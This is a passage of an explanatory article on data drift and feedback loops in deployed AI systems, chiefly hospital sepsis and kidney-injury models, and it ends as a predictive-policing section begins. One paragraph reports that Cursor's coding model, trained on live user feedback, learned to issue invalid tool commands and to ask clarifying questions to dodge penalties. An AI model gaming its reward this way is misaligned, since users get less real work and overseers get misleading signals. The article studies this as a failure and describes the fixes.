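# Feedback loops and drift in deployed AI systems, and what accuracy and robustness rules do about them

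## How AI systems get worse after deployment

Drift and feedback loops are two reasons why an AI system that did well in its developer's tests can do badly months or years later. Drift is any change over time in the data that a deployed system receives, whatever the cause. For example, the population ages, fraudsters find new methods, or a pandemic changes what people buy. A feedback loop occurs when the system's outputs influence the data that it later receives, that its developer trains it on, or that people use to judge it. Feedback loops can therefore cause drift, but so can outside events. Hospitals, police forces, lenders and AI companies have all experienced at least one of these problems. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, addresses them partly by requiring accuracy and robustness. Robustness is, roughly, how well a system's performance holds up under errors, disturbances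 and changed conditions.

These systems learn from past cases. To predict whether applicants will repay a loan, a bank gathers records of old loans. Each record contains the inputs (income, debts, years in work) and a label, which is whether the loan was actually repaid. Training adjusts a model until its predictions fit those labels. Labels often arrive late, since a five-year loan takes five years to complete, and some never arrive. The bank can't know whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, a gap that researchers call selective labels.

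The two most important measures of quality are accuracy and calibration. Accuracy is how well outputs match the truth on a metric chosen for the system's purpose, such as the share of predictions that are correct. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 10% chance of default, about 100 of them should default. A model can lose calibration while staying accurate on some metrics. After a recession that doubles every borrower's risk, for example, it may still rank borrowers correctly from safest to riskiest, even though every probability it produces is half what it should be. A lender that sets interest rates by those probabilities would set them too low.

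### What a test score covers

Before release, the developer usually keeps some of the collected cases out of training and tests the model on them. The resulting score estimates how well the model will perform on new cases from the same source and period. It applies to later cases only if they resemble the earlier ones.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, measured how much accuracy image models can lose on data from after their training period. Using 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, they trained models to tell male from female portraits on everything up to a cutoff year, then tested each model on years before and after the cutoff. Convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small local details, reached about 93% on unseen portraits from the last period in their training data but averaged 79% on later years. A much cruder network,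 with no built-in treatment of spatial layout, started at 69% and lost only seven points. Their explanation is that the details that best separate the classes in one era are also the most vulnerable to changes in hairstyle, clothing and image quality.

These averages span gaps of many decades, so they are weak evidence of how a model will do in its first year of use. The networks also differed in size, so the differences between them may not be due to design alone. The loss varies by task, too. Most types of text model lost only about three points when sorting scientific abstracts into seven subjects. Still, the models with the best scores in the portrait test declined fastest. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) cites a similar result from education, where newer detectors of students who game a tutoring program generalized less well to later data than older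 decision trees did.

### Input shift and concept drift

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The data that a model meets follow a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X)

Input shift is a change in P(X), the mix of cases that turn up, while P(Y|X) stays the same. P(Y|X) describes how outcomes depend on inputs, which is what the model has to learn. When it changes, the same input comes to imply a different outcome, and this is called concept drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives an example of each. Input shift occurs when a weather model built on autumn data is used in winter and the link between readings and weather holds as before. Concept drift occurs when a diagnostic model is used on a new strain of an illness and the same symptoms no longer point to the same disease.

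Terminology varies across the literature. Input shift is also called covariate shift, virtual drift and sometimes data drift, and concept drift is also called real drift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that some authors reserve "concept drift" for continuous changes and call abrupt ones "concept shift", while Khan and Sadaoui use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. For example, a flu wave makes flu more common without changing its symptoms. Label shift normally changes P(Y|X) as well. During the wave a cough is more likely to mean flu, so the wave is also concept drift.

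Suppose the bank's model gets 95% of its predictions right for salaried applicants and 75% for self-employed ones. At release, 90% of applicants are salaried, so overall accuracy is 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 75% = 93%. If the self-employed share then rises from 10% to 40%, overall accuracy falls to 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 75% = 87%. Wrong predictions nearly double, from 7 in 100 to 13 in 100, even though the model's accuracy within each group hasn't changed.

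Suppose outcomes in group B then change. A slump in the building trade makes self-employed applicants much more likely to default, even when their incomes and debts are the same as before, and the model's accuracy on them falls from 75% to 60%.

| Situation | Mix A/B | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 90/10 | 95% | 75% | 93% |
| After input shift | 60/40 | 95% | 75% | 87% |
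| After concept drift in B as well | 60/40 | 95% | 60% | 81% |

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, set out this bookkeeping as a formula. Let Z₀ be the model's average error for given inputs before the change and Z₁ the same after it, and let E₀ and E₁ be averages over the old and new mix of cases. Then:

change in error = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

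The bracket is the part due to input shift. It holds the error rates fixed and changes only the mix, which gives 13% − 7%, or six points. The last term is the part due to the changed link between inputs and outcomes. The error rate rose 15 points for 40% of applicants, which also gives six points. This even split depends on the mix. If the slump had come while the self-employed were still a tenth of applicants, overall accuracy would have fallen only from 93% to 91.5%, and hardly anyone would have noticed that the model had become much worse for them. Singh and colleagues designed their method to catch such cases by searching for subgroups with a large decline, even where the average barely moves.

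Input shift and concept drift need different remedies. The standard approach to input shift is to reweight the old training cases to match the new mix. Under concept drift, the old labels mislead, and the developer needs new ones. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls concept drift perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because it changes P(Y|X), which is what such models estimate. Credit-risk validation can make the same distinction. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) starts from a fall in the KS statistic, a common measure of how well a credit score separates good borrowers from bad. The framework tests whether a changed composition of applicants or input shift explains the fall, and attributes only the unexplained remainder to the model itself.

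The line between input shift and concept drift also depends on which inputs the model receives. If the bank's model has no field for employment status, salaried and self-employed applicants with the same income give it the same input, so a change in their proportions changes the outcome associated with that income. The same change is therefore input shift for a model that has the field and concept drift for one that doesn't. This may be why examples in the literature don't always agree. Khan and Sadaoui class holiday spending habits as real drift and fraudsters' new tactics as virtual drift, though the opposite seems at least as natural.

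Input shift can be detected from the inputs themselves, which a bank, for example, has on the day of an application. Concept drift generally shows only when labels come in. Where true labels are scarce, people who run medical systems often use substitutes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) mentions billing codes, laboratory results, and readmission within 30 days in place of 90-day outcomes. It warns that these proxies can add noise or degrade over time, so the measure used to check the system may be drifting too.

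The speed of a change also matters. Some changes are abrupt, like the shift in consumer behaviour when COVID-19 arrived. Others are gradual, with old and new patterns occurring side by side for a while as the new one slowly takes over. Khan and Sadaoui separate this from incremental drift, in which the pattern moves through intermediate stages, as when a changing climate affects crops. Some patterns disappear and return, like Christmas shopping, which is a reason not to discard old data too quickly. Abrupt changes do their damage at once but tend to get noticed, while slow ones can be mistaken for noise for a long time.

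### Feedback loops

In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) distinguish exogenous changes, such as a flu wave, which happen with or without a model, from endogenous changes, which a model's own deployment causes. Performative prediction is the theory of endogenous changes, in which deploying a model changes the distribution it predicts. Lee and Zrnic (2026) point out in *Partially Performative Prediction* that real systems seldom face only one of the two kinds of change.

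*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) classifies these loops by following a decision from start to finish. A person comes forward from some population. That person has real characteristics, such as creditworthiness, that nobody observes directly, so the model uses measured features as proxies. It makes a prediction from those features, and a decision is based on that prediction. The outcome is known later and may be added to the data for the next round of training. The decision can feed back into this process at five points.

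An AI system's decisions can change whom its developer gets data from, which creates a sampling feedback loop. If a voice assistant understands non-native speakers poorly, they stop using it, and the developer then collects speech mostly from native speakers. In an individual feedback loop, the decisions change people themselves. For example, a news app that keeps recommending one kind of political article may shift its readers' opinions. A feature feedback loop changes only the measurements used to represent people's traits. A borrower who gets a loan and repays it ends up with a higher credit score, and the time someone spends on a video depends partly on which videos the platform showed them, whether or not their tastes have changed.

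In an outcome feedback loop, the decision changes the outcome the model was predicting. A bank that considers an applicant a bad risk charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the last type, the ML model feedback loop, decisions affect the data used later to train or test the model. An employer learns how well people work only if it hires them, so a hiring model never gets labels for the applicants it screened out, a problem known as selective labels.

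People may also react to a system on purpose, which Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial loop. Cramming for an entrance test changes a real characteristic if the student ends up better prepared, but only a feature if the student has just learned test tricks. Several loops can run at once, and lending can involve all five types.

The same system can amplify or dampen errors depending on conditions, so Pagan and colleagues examine where each feedback loop settles rather than sorting the types into amplifying and dampening. They simulated a platform that recommends a single item to 1,000 users in two groups, and retrained the model after every round. In all but the feature simulation, one group was on average more interested in the item than the other.

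| Loop | What happens in the simulation | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Users without the recommendation leave, and newcomers tend to resemble those who stayed | The less interested group shrinks from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | The recommendation raises interest, and its absence lowers it | Interests polarise and the gap between the groups widens |
| Outcome | The recommendation makes a click likelier, and its absence makes one less likely | Predictions end up about 0.2 away from true interest, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
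| ML model | The platform learns only from users who got the recommendation | The error vanishes soon for the more interested group, much later for the other |
| Feature | New clicks update a record that understated one group's interest | The understatement disappears |

The individual loop amplified an existing difference, the sampling and outcome loops created new distortions, and the feature loop dampened an error. The ML model loop also dampened an error, but unequally across groups. Pagan and colleagues attribute the neglected group's eventual correction to noise, which occasionally gave one of its members a recommendation. These results depend on the set-up. The feature loop dampened the error because the new clicks were accurate, and it would not do so on a platform where clicks are misleading.

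Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out what determines whether the training data stays stable when models learn from their own outputs. For example, a dataset might contain photographs of female healthcare workers, two thirds labeled "nurse" and one third labeled "doctor", with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always picks the likelier label calls every new photograph a nurse. It is right 67% of the time on the original data, and no other policy is more accurate there. But if 900 of its labels are added to 900 original ones in the next training set, the share of "nurse" labels rises from 67% to 83%. A model that assigns labels at random in the proportions of its training data is right only 56% of the time, but it keeps the share at 67%.

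Fresh human labels hold the process in check. Suppose each retrained model departs from the bias in its training data by at most δ, and each round adds m new labels from people and k from the model. Taori and Hashimoto prove that total amplification then never exceeds δ × (m + k)/m. With equal numbers that is twice δ; with nine model labels for every human one, ten times. (They call a small δ "consistent calibration", which is not calibration in the ordinary sense.)

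*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) observes that feedback loops also skew evaluation when data shaped by a system's earlier choices enter the test set. For example, a bank that tests its new model only on loans it granted learns nothing about the applicants it refused.

### Fixed models, batch retraining and online learning

Developers can leave a model unchanged after release, replace it from time to time with one trained on newer data (batch retraining), or update it continuously on the data it receives in use (online learning). Feedback loops can do harm in all three cases.

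People respond to a model's outputs even when the model is fixed and doesn't learn from them. Suppose a voice assistant is 95% accurate for native speakers, who make up 60% of its users, and 75% accurate for non-native speakers, who make up the other 40%. Its overall accuracy is 87%. If the non-native speakers stop using it, measured accuracy rises to 95%, even though the model hasn't changed and nobody gets better service.

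Batch retraining is the usual response to drift, either on a schedule or when a test detects a change. It works when the recent past is a fair guide to the near future. Lee and Zrnic conclude from their mathematical analysis that retraining on the latest data copes with mild shifts but fails when shifts are unpredictable. Feedback loops add a separate problem because the old model partly shapes the newer data. If a hiring model wrongly rejects people without a degree, the next training set will include hardly any of them, and its successor will have little evidence to correct the error. Similarly, if a bank's high interest rates cause defaults, its next model will be trained on those defaults as if the borrowers had been bad risks all along.

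Online learning follows drift most closely, and it also shortens the feedback loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a method close to online learning at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, become rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Cursor can produce a new version as often as every five hours. It reports that the method made the model's edits stay in users' code 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

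The training also went wrong twice. At first, the company discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Invalid commands were therefore never penalised, and training pushed the model towards issuing them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, the model could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking the user a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit, and it began to edit less often.

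Cursor ran each version through its test suites before release. It fixed the broken commands by changing the system's design to keep them in the training data as negative examples. It found the fall in editing through monitoring, and then changed the reward. A law can require tests before release, impose duties about how a system is built, or require monitoring once it is in use. For each of the failures in hospitals, policing, lending, chatbots and generative models, the question is which of these measures could have caught it, and whether any could have done so in time.

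## Hospital risk models whose patients and outcomes change

Hospitals use risk models to find patients who are about to get worse, so that doctors and nurses can act in time. These models drift because patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Their purpose also creates a feedback loop. If a warning leads to treatment that prevents the predicted event, the correct prediction looks like a false alarm in the hospital's records.

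The Epic Sepsis Model is one of the best-documented examples. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and it contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids can save lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version of Epic's sepsis model as a penalised logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted items from a patient's record and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic fitted it to records from three healthcare organisations. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes during a hospital stay. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system,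 set alerts for scores of 6 or more, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed Michigan's committee on clinical AI, explains that the score is the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. So even if the model were perfectly calibrated, 94 of every 100 patients with a score of 6 would not develop sepsis in that time. An alert only prompts someone to re-examine the patient, order tests or begin antibiotics.

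### The Michigan validation

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model against Michigan Medicine's records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis by combining the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with diagnostic codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ failure. By that definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

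The main measure was the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the threshold of 6, it missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%), even though it produced alerts for 6,971 stays (18%). About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis, and many of those patients were already getting antibiotics. The model picked out only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

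Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 and disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's doesn't show that the model had decayed since Epic tested it. To demonstrate drift, researchers need to apply the same model in the same place, with the same definitions, at two different times. The 2021 study measured one hospital system over one period, which ended before the pandemic began.

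At least three other things could explain the gap: Epic had fitted the model to patients elsewhere, its performance varied widely between hospitals, and Epic defined sepsis differently. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. Almost all the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considered its definition of sepsis too imprecise to be clinically meaningful because it relied on billing codes alone.

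The result also depends on which predictions evaluators count. Kamran and colleagues tested the model on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020 and changed only the point after which they stopped counting its predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
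| Only those before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The original model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. When a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the score went up, and an evaluation that included that score counted the doctor's suspicion as a correct prediction by the model. Researchers call this label leakage. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered tests or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. When Kamran and colleagues removed every prediction made after those orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

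### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems. The new version sent the alerts while the old one ran silently, so both scored the same patients. The new version was better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

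False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. The model also needs a blood count to work reliably in a patient's first hour. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, and the evaluation excluded them.

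This version's measured accuracy also depends on what is counted. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), the AUC was 0.86 when researchers judged each hospital stay as a whole, but 0.62 when they judged each prediction separately, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Judging whole stays gives the model credit if its score crosses the threshold at any time before sepsis sets in, but nurses have to deal with the alerts one by one.

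Wong, Currey and colleagues began collecting data at each site immediately after the switch. Their results therefore show how well the new version performs soon after tuning, but not how well it will perform after several years.

### Gradual drift in kidney-injury models

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis and colleagues, 2017) provides better evidence on how models age. The researchers built seven models that predict whether a patient will suffer sudden kidney damage in hospital. They trained all seven on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, then tested each on admissions from the following nine years. Because the study used past records, the predictions could not have affected anyone's care, so the models themselves could not have created a feedback loop.

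All seven models continued to rank patients about as well as before. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, put the AUC at roughly 0.75 throughout. But calibration got worse, and every model increasingly overestimated risk. Kidney injuries had fallen from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%. If nothing else had changed, a model that kept predicting the old average would have overstated risk by about a quarter. Patients were also older by the end, more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes, and their medication had changed.

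The regression models' overestimates grew over the years, while those of the random forest (an average of many decision trees) and the neural network stayed small and stable. Davis and colleagues linked the general overestimation to the falling injury rate. The models began to perform differently from one another when concept drift occurred, meaning that the relationships between patients' characteristics and kidney injury changed.

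Regressions don't always deteriorate most. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis that also covers models of death within 30 days of admission, found that one form of penalised logistic regression held up about as well as the random forest on that task. In Holzinger and Colletti's portrait test, a cruder network held up better. Both results are reasons to test how a particular model deteriorates instead of judging by its type.

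EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, is a more extreme example. Van Calster and colleagues report its predictions and actual mortality across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, predicted risk had risen to 7.6% while mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The formula was fixed, so the average prediction rose because patients' recorded characteristics had become riskier. This input shift raised the predictions while concept drift lowered mortality, so predicted risk went from about 1.4 times the actual rate to 2.7 times.

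Errors like these matter even if the model ranks patients perfectly. If an operation's real risk of death is under 3%, a patient who is told it is 7.6% may refuse the operation. Inflated scores also produce more alerts in a system with a fixed alert threshold. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would miss both problems.

Some models need attention sooner than others. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland, in which models that predicted death in hospital remained effective for more than a year after training and then gradually declined. Davis and colleagues advise against relying only on yearly or twice-yearly updates, because performance can fall quickly between them.

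### Abrupt change in the pandemic

In April 2020 Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the arrival of COVID-19 changed the mix of patients and caused spurious alerts. It also changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so concept drift occurred alongside input shift. Before the pandemic, a fever in a hospital patient was a fairly good reason to suspect a bacterial infection. When wards filled with COVID-19 patients, a fever became much weaker evidence.

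Other hospitals had a similar jump in alerts. The University of Michigan reports that daily alerts across 24 hospitals in four health systems rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had cut their patient numbers by 35% to prepare for the surge. The number of alerts per patient therefore more than doubled.

Some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and a model that works well should produce more alerts for sicker patients. Singh, who co-wrote both studies, gives this as one explanation and dataset shift as another. Researchers can't distinguish between the two from the number of alerts alone. They would need to know what share of the alerts were correct before and after the change, and the 24-hospital study was only descriptive.

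Before any formal test revealed the problem, nurses at Michigan reported that the number of alerts had become unmanageable, and their reports led the hospital to pause the alerts. Switching off the original model probably did patients little harm, because it had added little to what Michigan's clinicians already knew. The decision would be much harder with a model that regularly identified cases nobody else had spotted.

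Sudden shifts can also start inside the hospital while its patients stay the same. Finlayson and colleagues list several examples. A routine software update can change how the record system defines a variable that a model uses. Adopting a new edition of the diagnostic codes can change which patients fall under a given code. A more sensitive blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, changes what a detectable level means. A hospital usually knows about such changes in advance, so it can check its models before the changes take effect, which it could not do with the pandemic.

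### When treatment prevents the predicted event

Suppose a model monitors 1,000 patients for sudden deterioration and flags 100 of them. If nobody acts on the flags, 40 of those 100 will deteriorate, along with 20 of the other 900. The hospital then turns on the alerts, and doctors treat all 100 flagged patients, which prevents 30 of the 40 deteriorations in that group.

| | Nobody acts on the flags | Doctors treat flagged patients |
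|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Alerts that look right | 40% | 10% |
| Deteriorations that the model flagged | 67% | 33% |
| Risk a retrained model learns for flagged patients | 40% | 10% |

The alerts have spared 30 people, and the model's predictions are as good as before. But in the records, nine in ten alerts now appear to have been false, and the model appears to miss most cases. A hospital that relied on these figures might abandon a tool that was working well.

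Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, demonstrated the effect with a published model and its patient records. In the records, they changed some flagged patients from untreated to treated, and then some of those patients' outcomes from bad to good. The model's predictions stayed the same, but its AUC fell further the more often doctors treated patients and the better the treatment worked. In a separate simulation, raising the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points was enough to distort the measured share of alerts that were correct by about 65%.

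Retraining can make the problem worse. In the example, a new model trained on the later records estimates only a 10% risk for patients like the 100 flagged ones. If the hospital's alert threshold is 20%, these patients no longer trigger an alert. Doctors stop treating them early, and 40 in 100 deteriorate again. The next round of retraining raises the risk estimate, the alerts return, and the cycle can start over.

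Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this kind of damage using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the models and how well the resulting treatment worked. In each case they set the model's threshold to catch 90% of true cases, then measured its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom it left unflagged.

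In simulations by Vaid and colleagues, a model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after being retrained once on data that its own use had altered. When they built the death model after a kidney-injury model was already in use, it lost 8% to 15%, because treatment for kidney injury had changed who died. When the two models ran side by side, each lowered the other's effective accuracy by between 1% and 28%. They concluded that no single method of updating works in every case. The ranges are wide because the results depend heavily on clinicians' behaviour, which hospitals rarely know in advance.

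A feedback loop can also make a sepsis model look better than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if a clinician had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both. If the patient also has signs of organ failure, they then count as a sepsis case that the model predicted, whether or not they had an infection. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated their accuracy figures. They found no significant change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the switch. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because prevented cases and extra recorded ones could cancel out.

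*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023 preprint) suggests that the original Epic model's poor results in 2021 may have arisen because useful alerts had made the remaining cases harder to predict. This is unlikely to be the main explanation. In the 2026 comparison, the old version ran silently, so no one was acting on its scores, and it still did worse than the new one at every site.

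### Self-fulfilling prophecies

When a treatment is scarce or hard on the body, doctors may reserve it for the patients with the best prospects rather than those at highest risk. For example, clinicians use the Manchester score to spare small cell lung cancer patients with a poor outlook the burden of treatment expected to be futile. In such cases, predicting a poor outcome can help bring it about.

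Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can harm patients this way and still appear accurate. In their example, a hospital wants to reduce radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer because of its side effects, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours generally die sooner, so the model predicts short survival for them and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients who would have benefited.

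Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 60 survive for six months with or without it. In the fast group, 40 survive with it but only 20 without it. While everyone gets treatment, tumour growth rate predicts six-month survival with an AUC of 0.60. If the hospital stops treating the fast group, 20 more people die within six months, and the AUC rises to 0.71 because the difference in survival between the groups has widened.

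A change in AUC therefore means little unless the reader knows who used to get treatment. Under the conditions that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, a fall in AUC is a good sign if no one used to receive the treatment and the hospital now gives it to high-risk patients. A rise is a bad sign if everyone used to receive it and the hospital now restricts it to patients with good prospects. High accuracy in tests before release does not rule out harm, because whether the new policy helps depends on the effect of the treatment. The proofs assume a single yes-or-no patient characteristic and an earlier policy of treating everybody or nobody, so they show that such harm is possible but not how common it is in hospitals.

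Calibration is more revealing in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicts 40% survival for the fast group and only 20% now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after release, it has made no difference to patients' outcomes. Either it hasn't changed who gets treatment, or it has changed treatment only where treatment has no effect, so a useful model must lose calibration. Nobody acted on the kidney-injury models' predictions, but those models lost calibration too because injuries became rarer. A hospital that finds its model overestimating risk can't tell from that alone whether its alerts are working or its patients have changed.

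*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) applies the idea to ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival, and a model predicts a lower chance for people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. These patients no longer receive ECMO, so more of them die, and the new records support the original prediction. If ECMO then improves enough to save such patients, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer offers them the treatment.

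Acting on a prediction can hide whether it was right, even when doing so doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change what happens from those that change only how it happens. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the prediction of death was right, but the death doesn't confirm it. Withdrawing treatment would also have killed the patient if the prediction had been wrong, so the records would look the same in both cases.

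### Remedies and their costs

In the least intrusive proposal, Vaid and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have to log when clinicians use a model, so that later developers can tell which outcomes it may have influenced. The log alone doesn't correct anything, so someone still has to decide what to do with the affected cases.

One option is to add treatment as an input to the model. Ansari and colleagues object that this works only if treated and untreated patients with the same values for the other inputs are otherwise alike. They seldom are, because doctors treat the patients who worry them. The model may then learn to associate treatment with danger and predict a higher risk when treatment has actually lowered it. Antibiotic orders were a misleading input of this kind in the original Epic model.

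Developers could instead give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) discusses this idea for decisions to withhold treatment. The approach leaves less data to learn from, especially as more hospitals use the model. The remaining high-risk cases may also be unusual, since many would be patients whose doctors had a reason to disregard the prediction.

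A more direct solution is to withhold the alerts for some patients, chosen at random. Their outcomes show how accurate the model still is, because no one has acted on its predictions. But some of these patients will come to harm that an alert would have prevented. If the hospital in the example above withheld a tenth of its alerts, 10 flagged patients in every 1,000 patients would go without early treatment, and 4 of them would deteriorate instead of 1. The hospital would gain only ten usable observations for those three avoidable deteriorations. Ansari and colleagues consider the ethical problem most serious once clinicians have come to rely on a tool in normal care. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of the sepsis model silently, but could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts.

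The case for withholding a model is much stronger before a hospital adopts it, when nobody knows whether it helps. Finlayson and colleagues suggest first running a model silently in a new setting, which measures its accuracy there without affecting care. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers give only some clinicians access to the model and compare patient outcomes between the groups. This is the best protection against a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy, because it measures patients' health instead of the quality of predictions. But such trials aren't always feasible, and drift can undo a good result after the trial ends.

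Hospitals can also track patients' outcomes over time without a comparison group. This might reveal a serious harm, especially if they look at vulnerable groups separately, but it is weak evidence about the model. Outcomes may improve because of the season or a new drug, or fail to improve because clinicians ignore accurate alerts or have no effective treatment.

Ansari and colleagues propose to estimate what would have happened without the model. If CE is the change in the overall rate of bad outcomes that the model causes, and P(A) is the share of patients with an alert, then:

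corrected share of right alerts = observed share − CE / P(A)

In the 1,000-patient example, the alerts cut deteriorations from 60 to 30, so CE is −0.03, and P(A) is 0.10. The corrected share is 10% + 30% = 40%, which is the true figure. A hospital can't observe CE, because it would need to know how its patients would have done without the alerts. It can estimate CE from how much the treatment lowers risk and how many more patients now receive it. Here an extra tenth of patients get a treatment that lowers their risk by 30 percentage points, which again gives −0.03.

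In simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. The effect of treatment is hard to estimate, however, because no test can prove that researchers have accounted for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients. An error in that estimate could hide real decay. If treatment lowered risk by only 10 points and the hospital assumed 30, it would conclude that its alerts were right 40% of the time when the true figure was 20%. The method also assumes that a model affects care only through its alerts and makes one prediction per patient. Ansari and colleagues leave repeated predictions to future work, so their method doesn't yet cover a model like Epic's, which produces a new score every 15 minutes.

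## Predictive policing that learns from its own patrols

A police force knows only about the offences that people report and those that its own officers discover, and officers discover more where they patrol more. Software that uses records of these offences to choose the next day's patrols also influences what later records will contain. Pagan and colleagues class this as an ML model feedback loop, the same type as in hiring and lending.

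### From crime records to patrols

Place-based predictive policing forecasts where crime will happen, not who will commit it. The best-known product is PredPol, an American system whose developers published its algorithm. It divides a city into squares of 500 by 500 feet and uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the expected crime rate in square r at time t:

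λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

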